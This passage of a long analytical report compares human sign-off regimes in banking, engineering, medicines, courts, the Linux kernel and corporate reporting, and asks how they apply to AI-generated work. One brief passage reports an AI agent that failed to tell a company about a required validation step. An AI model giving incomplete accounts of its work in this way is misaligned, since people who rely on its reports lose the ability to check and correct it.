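Such penalties also seem far from certain. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and 16 into other people under the regime, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. An investigation can end without a penalty. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000, but that was for trying to identify a whistleblower, a different kind of failing.

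#### Did behaviour improve?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that behaviour had improved. But the firms were judging their own conduct, and they had a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

Under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime, firms must also certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The certificate covers the person, not a particular piece of work. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. Respondents were more critical of this requirement than of the rules for senior managers. Large firms described thousands of individual assessments a year with no clear benefit, and several respondents considered the certificate a formality.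 A small minority thought it encouraged accountability among staff below the top level and feared that standards would slip without it, particularly at smaller firms.

Firms tend to find a rule useless when they have to pay for it, so their complaints do not prove that the annual certificate failed. But the same firms mostly supported keeping senior managers accountable, which makes their criticism of the certificate more credible than a general complaint about regulation. Several also reported that the regime puts off candidates from abroad, especially Americans. This suggests that people take the personal risk seriously, but not that they check more carefully once in the job.

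The government intends to remove the annual certificate and the detailed requirements on statements of responsibilities from statute, and let the regulators decide what should replace them. It would also let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators without waiting for approval. Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. Together with the regulators, the government wants to halve the burden of the regime. Most of the changes that needed no legislation took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The rest depend on a bill, described in Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, that the government announced in the King's Speech on 13 May.

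### The engineer's seal

US states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on the drawings for buildings, bridges and other works. Building departments usually refuse structural drawings without a seal. In general, engineers may seal other people's work only if they were in "responsible charge" of it, which means they directly controlled and personally supervised the work while it was being done.

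Suppose the manufacturer needs a roof for a new warehouse. An engineer in responsible charge would decide how much snow the roof must bear and how the beams should carry it, and would review the calculations as the design develops. An engineer who instead seals a drafting company's finished drawings within hours of receiving them is doing what engineers call plan stamping, which breaks the rules even if the roof is safe.

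Florida's rules require the engineer who seals a document to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt of the engineer's competence. An engineer who wants to take over and reuse a design that another engineer has sealed must re-create the original work, including the calculations, rather than just read through the finished drawings. They must also be able to produce evidence that they re-created it.

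Engineers have some power because construction normally cannot start without their seal. But clients choose and pay their engineers, and an engineer who refuses to seal a design may lose the job to one who will. State licensing boards enforce the rules on seals, often after a complaint or an accident. They can reprimand or fine engineers and suspend or revoke their licences, and serious violations can be crimes.

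#### The Hyatt walkways

In July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the nuts under the upper walkway had to carry only that walkway. To make the structure easier to build, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one.

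If each walkway put a load *P* on a connection, the upper connection now had to carry 2*P*. Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required, and the change reduced that to about 30%.

Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer under him. Duncan assured the architect that the new arrangement was sound without doing the calculations to check. Gillum had neither reviewed the connection nor made sure that somebody else had. Both engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri's licensing authorities rejected this defence and revoked both men's licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

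In accounting terms, the engineers had treated the fabricator's drawings as a sub-certification. Missouri held that Gillum could delegate the work but remained responsible for it once he had sealed the drawings, even if he did not know about the flaw.

#### A second pair of eyes

Engineers sometimes add a check by a firm that took no part in the design. In March 2018, a new footbridge at Florida International University collapsed before it opened, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed errors in the designer's calculations and found that the independent reviewer had failed to catch them. The reviewer had first proposed to do the job in ten weeks for $110,000, then agreed to seven weeks and $61,000. It analysed the design of the finished bridge but not the stages of construction.

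The reviewer ran calculations before signing for the design, so its review was more than a formality, but it checked too little, and arguably the wrong thing. The structure fell while it was unfinished, and the builders could learn nothing from the reviewer's signature about the structure in that state.

### The Qualified Person

A company licensed to make medicines in the EU must have at least one Qualified Person, a scientist who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. This person must have a degree in pharmacy, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and normally at least two years' experience in medicines manufacturing. The Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested the batch as the law and the medicine's licence require, and records this in a register that inspectors can examine.

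The licence sets limits for the test results in advance. If each tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, and the laboratory finds 93%, the Qualified Person cannot certify the batch and the company cannot sell it. Other cases need judgement. If every result is within the limits but a machine stopped unexpectedly for an hour, the stoppage is investigated and the Qualified Person then has to decide whether it could have affected quality.

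EU guidance lets Qualified Persons rely on laboratory staff, production managers and supplier audits instead of running every test and watching every machine themselves, provided they have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. They could therefore receive false test results, much as SABIS received optimistic assurances from TSB's suppliers. But a Qualified Person can usually compare a measurement with a limit, while Abarca had to judge a letter about another company's confidence.

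The batch system also makes a refusal to certify less damaging. If a Qualified Person rejects a batch, the company loses only that batch, whereas a chief executive who will not certify the annual report holds up the whole company's accounts and alarms its investors. But a Qualified Person who certifies several batches a day may stop reading the records closely, as a division controller may after forty quarterly forms.

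National inspectors visit the factories and examine the records, and government laboratories test samples of medicines. For vaccines and medicines made from blood, authorities can insist on testing a batch themselves before the company sells it. National authorities can suspend Qualified Persons who neglect their duties, and national law determines any further penalty. A company can replace a Qualified Person who refuses too often to certify batches, but it must tell the regulator immediately if the replacement is unexpected.

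The EU has been rewriting its medicines law, but the changes probably won't much affect who can do this job. ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the proposed directive moves the qualification requirements into an annex but brings "no real relief". The academy's news list reported final approval of the legislation on 2 December 2026.

#### What the draft annex on AI would allow

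Medicines companies in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making and testing medicines. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on *Annex 22*, a six-page addition to these rules. It covers AI in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

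Under the draft, companies could use a trained model for such work only if it did not change during use and always gave the same output for the same input. A fixed image classifier that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject" could qualify. Companies could use generative AI and large language models only for less critical work, such as drafting training material, and only if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

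*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the draft never mentions AI agents. The ban would still cover an agent built on a large language model, so the agent could not decide whether a batch met its specification, even if a Qualified Person signed afterwards.

For the models it permits, the draft requires the company to set acceptance criteria before testing and to keep the test data away from anyone developing the model. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, a model that catches 88% fails. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so many would have to start by testing their own staff.

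Two clauses in Europe's draft Annex 22 apply to people who make decisions with a model's help. A company that has tested the model less thoroughly must state the operator's responsibility in its description of how it will use the model. It must also train operators, monitor whether they perform consistently and keep records of the process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes this as accepting less testing of the model in exchange for more evidence about the reviewer. Sarbanes-Oxley has no equivalent, since nobody measures how well a certifying officer reviews a report.

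The same article describes an error that careful review can miss. A consultant, Sachin Bhandari, advised a company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results, they found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high risk. The tool was trained on incidents from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When an incident report lacked the words used at the factory, the tool rated the risk low or medium.

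Suppose 10% of the incidents at that site really were high risk. A reviewer who saw five ratings, none of them high, would have had no reason for suspicion, because correct ratings would produce that result 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 50 ratings, the probability falls to about 0.5%. A person who signs for one output at a time may therefore need somebody else to examine the outputs together.

Regulators may drop the ban on language models. ISPE, an engineering association for the medicines industry, asked them to permit adaptive and probabilistic models under certain conditions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about what safeguards might make generative AI acceptable. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the agency's questions to experts, including how much human oversight would still be necessary and whether there are critical decisions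 for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

The annex drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. By June, the planned date had slipped to early 2027, according to minutes from EMA (2026). The annex was still a draft in early November.

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to draft specifications and production records, then put the documents into use without adequate human review. According to *When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?*, an article by the compliance software vendor KQ2, the company said it had missed a required validation step because the agent had not told it the step was necessary.

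### Compared with the officer at the end of a cascade

| | What the signer must have done | Power over the work | Outside check | Liable for carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US certifying officer | Reviewed the report and evaluated controls | Can refuse to sign the whole report | Auditor, at larger companies | Disputed under the certification rule |
| UK senior manager | Taken reasonable steps in a defined area | Runs the area and can delay decisions | PRA and FCA supervision | Yes |
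| US professional engineer | Controlled the work during design | Can withhold the seal | Building department; licensing board | Yes, in serious cases |
| EU Qualified Person | Ensured that the batch met set requirements | Can refuse each batch | Inspectors and government laboratories | Yes, through suspension |

Engineers must know the work better than certifying officers do, because they have to follow it from the start. The experiments on accountability give some support to this arrangement, since an engineer knows from the start that a licensing board may ask for the reasoning behind the design.

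The Hyatt case shows that a board can punish someone who relied on unchecked work, but it does not show that the seal makes buildings safer. The punishment came after the collapse, which the same rules had not prevented. A low rate of collapse would not show that the seal prevents collapses either, because engineers also work under building codes and public officials review many of their plans.

The evidence that British banks behave better comes mainly from the banks themselves. The Abarca case shows only that a regulator can hold a manager responsible for accepting weak assurances without proving that he knew they were wrong. We can only guess whether other technology chiefs now question their suppliers' letters more closely. The PRA could find out by checking whether the assurances that bank boards receive before large computer migrations have included test results more often since 2023.

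The Qualified Person has the best means of checking, because laboratory tests catch faulty batches that a reader of documents would miss, though the tests would catch many of them whoever signed. US rules also require laboratory tests, but they give a company's quality control unit the power to approve or reject a batch and don't require a Qualified Person. Many factories supply both Europe and the US, so researchers could compare how often the two systems reject batches of the same medicine from the same factory, and how often faults appear after release. If they allowed for differences in the two markets' specifications, a lower fault rate in Europe would suggest that a named person with a veto adds some protection beyond the tests.

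## Signature rules already applied to AI-generated work

Europe's draft rules for medicines would keep language models out of decisions about a batch. Courts, software projects and publishers have mostly let people use AI and held whoever signs or publishes the result responsible. Court filings provide the most evidence, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and judges publish what they find.

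### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every motion and other written argument in a US federal civil case. Signers certify that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. Like company officers, they certify this to the best of their knowledge, but that knowledge must come from "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

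Ignorance can protect a certifying officer, but a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, even if they sincerely believed the case was real.

The Supreme Court treated this duty as personal in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). It held that a court could penalise only the individual who signed, not the law firm, because the rule was meant to make signers feel responsible. A 1993 amendment made firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances.

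#### Invented cases since 2023

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had read none of the cases it cited, and several did not exist. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

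The case made headlines around the world. Willison hoped the publicity would warn other professionals, but two years later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had started a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---:|
| July 2025 | 206 |
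| About April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from NPR (2025) and the latest from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of the early growth reflects Charlotin's own searching, since he began collecting cases only in spring 2025. American courts accounted for 1,492 of the cases in October (Vaquill, 2026), partly because their records are easier to search. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

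Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They also sign their filings, but they have no professional licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case.

#### Signing for a colleague

Other lawyers have since signed for a colleague's unchecked research, as LoDuca did. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer drafted a motion with his firm's AI tool, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. Two other lawyers had signed the motion without reading it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, but fined the other two $1,000 each. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer sent an AI-generated outline to colleagues at a second firm, who worked it into a brief without checking the citations. The two firms had to pay about $31,000.

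*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) brought a harsher response. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT to two motions a colleague had drafted. Neither Reeves nor the two other lawyers responsible for the motions checked the citations, although one of the two, William Lunsford, led the practice group.

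Judge Anna Manasco removed all three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show the decision to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not have been so many earlier cases to cite.

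Lunsford was in a similar position to a certifying officer who relies on experienced managers. But Manasco could discipline him within about two months of the motions, without a separate lawsuit, whereas the SEC took more than four years to penalise John Stumpf of Wells Fargo.

She did not penalise Butler Snow, which had a policy on AI that Reeves had ignored. A Delaware court treated another firm similarly in *Leiske v. Kidd*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court fined him $2,500 but did not fine the firm, because it had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Firms therefore have a good reason to adopt policies and run training, but both firms had done so and still filed false citations.

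### Whether heavier sanctions have worked

Courts now use a wider range of penalties than in 2023, though many fines are still small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined one lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes still win because they were right on the merits. Another lawyer relied on fictitious citations in three filings. A federal judge barred him from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

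Some lawyers have failed to check their briefs even after their opponents caught errors in them. In *Leiske*, the opposing side told the court that a brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed the law. The lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions. Masnick reported on the website Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them. Lawyers ought to be easiest to persuade to check right after a specific warning. However, these are two conspicuous failures, and nobody counts the lawyers who respond to a warning by reading every case they cited.

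#### The fall in 2026

Cases have become less frequent this year. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, a 19% fall from the first quarter to the third. It had 117 from the fourth quarter by 23 November.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases to the database. Subtracting the 117 newest cases from the November total leaves 2,217 from before October, but the database listed only 2,184 on 10 October. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added at least 33 older cases over the next six weeks.

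Charlotin himself mostly credits better models and tools, and independent research supports him. A Stanford study found that the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Better models should reduce errors in both groups, while the threat of losing a case or a licence should mainly affect lawyers. If the number of cases involving lawyers fell much faster, deterrence would probably be part of the reason, though lawyers may also have switched to better tools sooner. The database is free to download, so anyone could start this comparison.

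Better models may also weaken the incentive to check. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $400, to look up the citations in a brief. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that half of those are discovered.

| Chance that an unchecked brief contains an invented case | Cost if caught | Average cost of not checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | $5,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 20 | $100,000 | $2,500 |
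| 1 in 500 | $100,000 | $100 |

For a lawyer who cares only about money, a $5,000 fine is too small to justify the hour of checking. The risk of losing a client and a reputation worth $100,000 is enough while the tool makes frequent mistakes, but not once it invents a case in only one brief in 500. The lawyer would then stop checking. There would be fewer errors, but each one would be more likely to reach the judge.

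#### The missing total

Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate. An article from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, is titled *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*. AI use is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings rose from 100,000 to 400,000 while detected errors rose from 200 to 400, the error rate would halve, even though the database would show twice as many cases.

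Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or no court mentioned. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". By November 2026 he had concluded that hallucinations were not a major problem, saying that there were not that many cases, all things considered.

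Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to find. In *Leiske*, the brief cited real cases that did not support what it said about them, an error a lawyer can find only by reading the cases. Specialist research tools, which retrieve real documents before answering, have made errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33%, although those tests are now old.

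The UNC article also notes a change to Florida's court rules, which now require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 already implies this, but a lawyer who has not looked up the cases may find it harder to sign a specific statement about them than a general one, as with the specific questions on a sub-certification form.

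### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, and maintainers who pass the patch on add their own. The kernel therefore has a public version of the cascade of sign-offs that companies keep private.

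The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it. The rule grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

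However, the signature certifies only the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. It does not certify that anyone reviewed the code, so a contributor who has that right but never read the patch breaks the rule on review without signing anything false.

The documentation also normally requires an agent that looks for bugs to try to reproduce each one, write a fix and test it. The agent must state what it could not build or test, because maintainers lose time on unverified reports. Like the exceptions on a sub-certification form, this statement shows the next person what to check, but it relies on the agent to describe its own work accurately.

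#### The end of the disclosure tag

At first, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled in *coding-assistants* (2026) that the model was recorded so developers could find the affected code if a court ruled against the model's maker over copyright, or if the model turned out to write a particular kind of security flaw.

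Some developers thought the "Assisted-by" line gave software companies free advertising. In July 2026, Corbet circulated a change that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The August version of the Linux kernel documentation used the shorter form, so the line no longer identifies which model wrote a piece of code.

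By October, developers were proposing to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the next release carried the tag, although people believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the rule, and others ignored it. One developer argued in the *coding-assistants* discussion that nobody could prove a contributor had used AI, so the rule penalised people who admitted it. Another replied that maintainers would trust contributors less after catching them hiding AI use.

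The current documentation no longer mentions the tag. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes the news site LWN, reports that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but want the explanation in the accompanying message instead of the permanent record. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they used. That standard is sensible, but the signature is no evidence that anyone met it.

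Human reviewers are also in short supply. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one kernel reviewer gave up some duties because of the volume of poor AI-generated patches. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the project now also uses AI to help with reviews, with developers running several leading models on each patch in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes.

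### What the makers of coding tools promise

Companies that use coding agents usually rely on the tool's own controls and on the maker's terms of service. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, first published August 2026) compares the two. It examines the documentation for four tools, the terms of seven providers and the controls of the platforms where developers store code, following a code change from first request to release.

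Merging a change adds it to the main body of code. The four tools differ in whether a person must approve a change before it is merged, and their makers' terms differ in whether the customer must check the output.

| Tool | Control before merging | Duty to check in the maker's terms |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own change | Explicit for individuals; none found for volume customers |
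| Devin | Human review recommended | None stated |
| Cursor | An agent can approve changes below a risk level that the customer sets | Explicit |
| Claude Code | Review recommended; its automatic mode blocks changes that no person has approved | Explicit |

Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, but its product can evaluate a low-risk change itself and record the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber accept that this is probably not a legal contradiction, because a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it. But if a change later fails, the approval on file does not show whether a person ever reviewed the change.

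Human approval can also mean very little. By default, GitHub runs automated jobs on an agent's proposed change only after someone with the right permissions clicks a button to approve them. The documentation advises that person to read the code first, but once they click, the jobs run whether or not they have read it. Farrag and Saber found no record in any of the documentation that would show whether customers had done the checks the terms require.

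GitHub has one control that most sub-certification systems lack. If a project requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for a change cannot supply the approval, so a second person has to look at it.

Farrag and Saber studied documents, so their results do not show how developers behave. Their claims that something is missing also need some caution, because other readers found counterexamples to five of the first eight such claims. Farrag and Saber both used Claude to help prepare the study, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the providers they assessed.

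### AI work inside a certified financial report

AI-generated work can reach a certifying officer through the ordinary steps of preparing accounts. At the manufacturer, an AI agent might read the invoices and propose a journal entry that records $2 million of December sales as matching amounts in two accounts. An accountant finds the entry in a queue with 300 others and approves it. A second AI tool drafts the commentary on the year's results and attributes the higher sales to strong demand. Nobody questions this explanation because it agrees with the accounts.

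The division's finance chief then signs a sub-certification, which at nearly all companies includes no question about AI. Finally, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign the Section 302 certification, whose wording is the same whether a person or an agent prepared the figures.

Critics argue that this erodes the officers' basis for signing. Officers have always relied on other people's work, but somebody lower down, such as the billing supervisor, usually knew what had happened. If an agent does the matching and the accountant only approves its output, there may be nobody who knows. Asking more managers to sign would not help, because they would not know either.

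The knowledge qualifier makes the problem worse, because officers can more easily say truthfully that they know of no error when fewer people in the company know how the figures were produced. The paragraph on controls, which has no such qualifier, would therefore matter more, and the procedures that officers certify they evaluated would now include the agent. The *Jensen* ruling that officers need a sufficient basis for what they certify also supports this conclusion, although the case did not involve AI.

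Agents could also give officers a better basis for certifying than they have now. Suppose 50 of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices are wrong. A person who checks a random sample of 60 invoices has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one of the errors. An agent that compares all 10,000 with the shipping records and catches 90% of the errors would find 45. But the five it missed might all be of one kind, such as sales to a customer whose shipping records use an unfamiliar format.

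This benefit depends on separating the work from the check. Letting an agent check the entries it proposes would create the same weakness as letting sales staff enter their own invoices. A second agent built on the same model might make the same mistakes, so the company would still need to test a sample against evidence that neither agent produced, such as delivery receipts.

#### The COSO guidance

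In February 2026, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published guidance on controlling generative AI. COSO is a private body backed by accounting and auditing associations, and most US companies use its internal control framework for the assessment that Section 404 requires. The guidance applies that framework to AI, so companies do not need a separate system.

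The framework has five parts, and each raises a practical question for the manufacturer.

- Control environment: which manager is responsible for the agent's entries?
- Risk assessment: what could the agent get wrong, and how large could the error be?
- Control activities: who checks the entries, and against what evidence?
- Information and communication: do the finance chief and the auditor know which figures the agent prepared?
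- Monitoring: does anyone retest the agent after its maker changes the model?

Retesting matters more for software than for a clerk. A company may test an agent in March and rely on a different version in December without anyone in the accounts department noticing. If the officers certified the controls based on the March test, they would be vouching for a procedure the company no longer uses.

COSO's guidance could affect what counts as a reasonable evaluation, even though COSO cannot bind companies or change what officers sign. An auditor or regulator could ask why a company that uses the framework ignored COSO's advice on AI. The effect will probably depend on how many companies keep an auditor who tests their controls.

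### Published text and editorial responsibility

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that they did so. Publishers can skip the disclosure if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and "a natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for it.

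A legal person can be a company. Suppose a regional newspaper uses AI to write a report on the city budget. If an editor reviews the report and the company that owns the newspaper accepts editorial responsibility, the newspaper does not have to label the report, name the editor or have the editor sign anything. The exemption covers only text, so it would not excuse the newspaper from labelling a realistic fake video of the mayor.

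Making the company responsible puts liability on the party with more money to pay a fine or damages, and a newspaper can already be sued for publishing false and defamatory material. It also avoids blaming a junior employee who had to approve 80 articles in a shift. But an editor who is never publicly identified has less personal reason to read carefully, and the Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor could spend 30 seconds on the budget report or check every figure against the city's accounts.

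The exemption also gives publishers a reason to claim that they reviewed a text. A label may put readers off, while a quick review takes little effort and readers can't see it. Breaking the labelling rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a regulator would have to discover that AI wrote the text and then show that nobody properly reviewed it. Requiring publishers to record who reviewed each text and what they changed would make such cases easier to prove.

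Large organisations with reputations at stake can publish unchecked AI errors. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described a report by the accounting firm KPMG that was full of AI hallucinations.

Putting individual names on the work does not prevent such errors either. Researchers publish under their own names and depend on their reputations for jobs and funding. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The errors were especially common among small teams and early-career researchers, who may have had fewer colleagues to read a draft.

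## How well people check what AI produces

Many errors in AI-generated work are harder to spot than an invented citation, and holding people responsible for the work will do little good if they cannot find the errors. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in aviation and later among doctors who used decision-support software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis in which wrong advice from such software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when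 the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Those systems gave a category or an alert, while newer ones write letters, code and reports. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how well people check that output.

### Doctors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each before sending it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one corrected all four.

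*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a test in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and a third overlooked signs of a blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the doctors noticed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because the patients weren't real, but doctors with a full waiting room may also have less time than these volunteers did.

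Training people to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

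Other results are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the final assessments had fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists counted the hallucinations themselves, so the 6.5% excludes any they missed. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can often compare such a note with a recording or their own memory of the appointment. Omissions were harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

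### Programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

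In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They moved on when the check had passed and they were satisfied with the code, so they in effect signed off on each of the other 43 by mistake. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

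Most of them did check, and they relied on the automatic check alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 cases their own checks were too general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but could not fix it. A record of how many tests someone ran would therefore be poor evidence that the code was right.

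People who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

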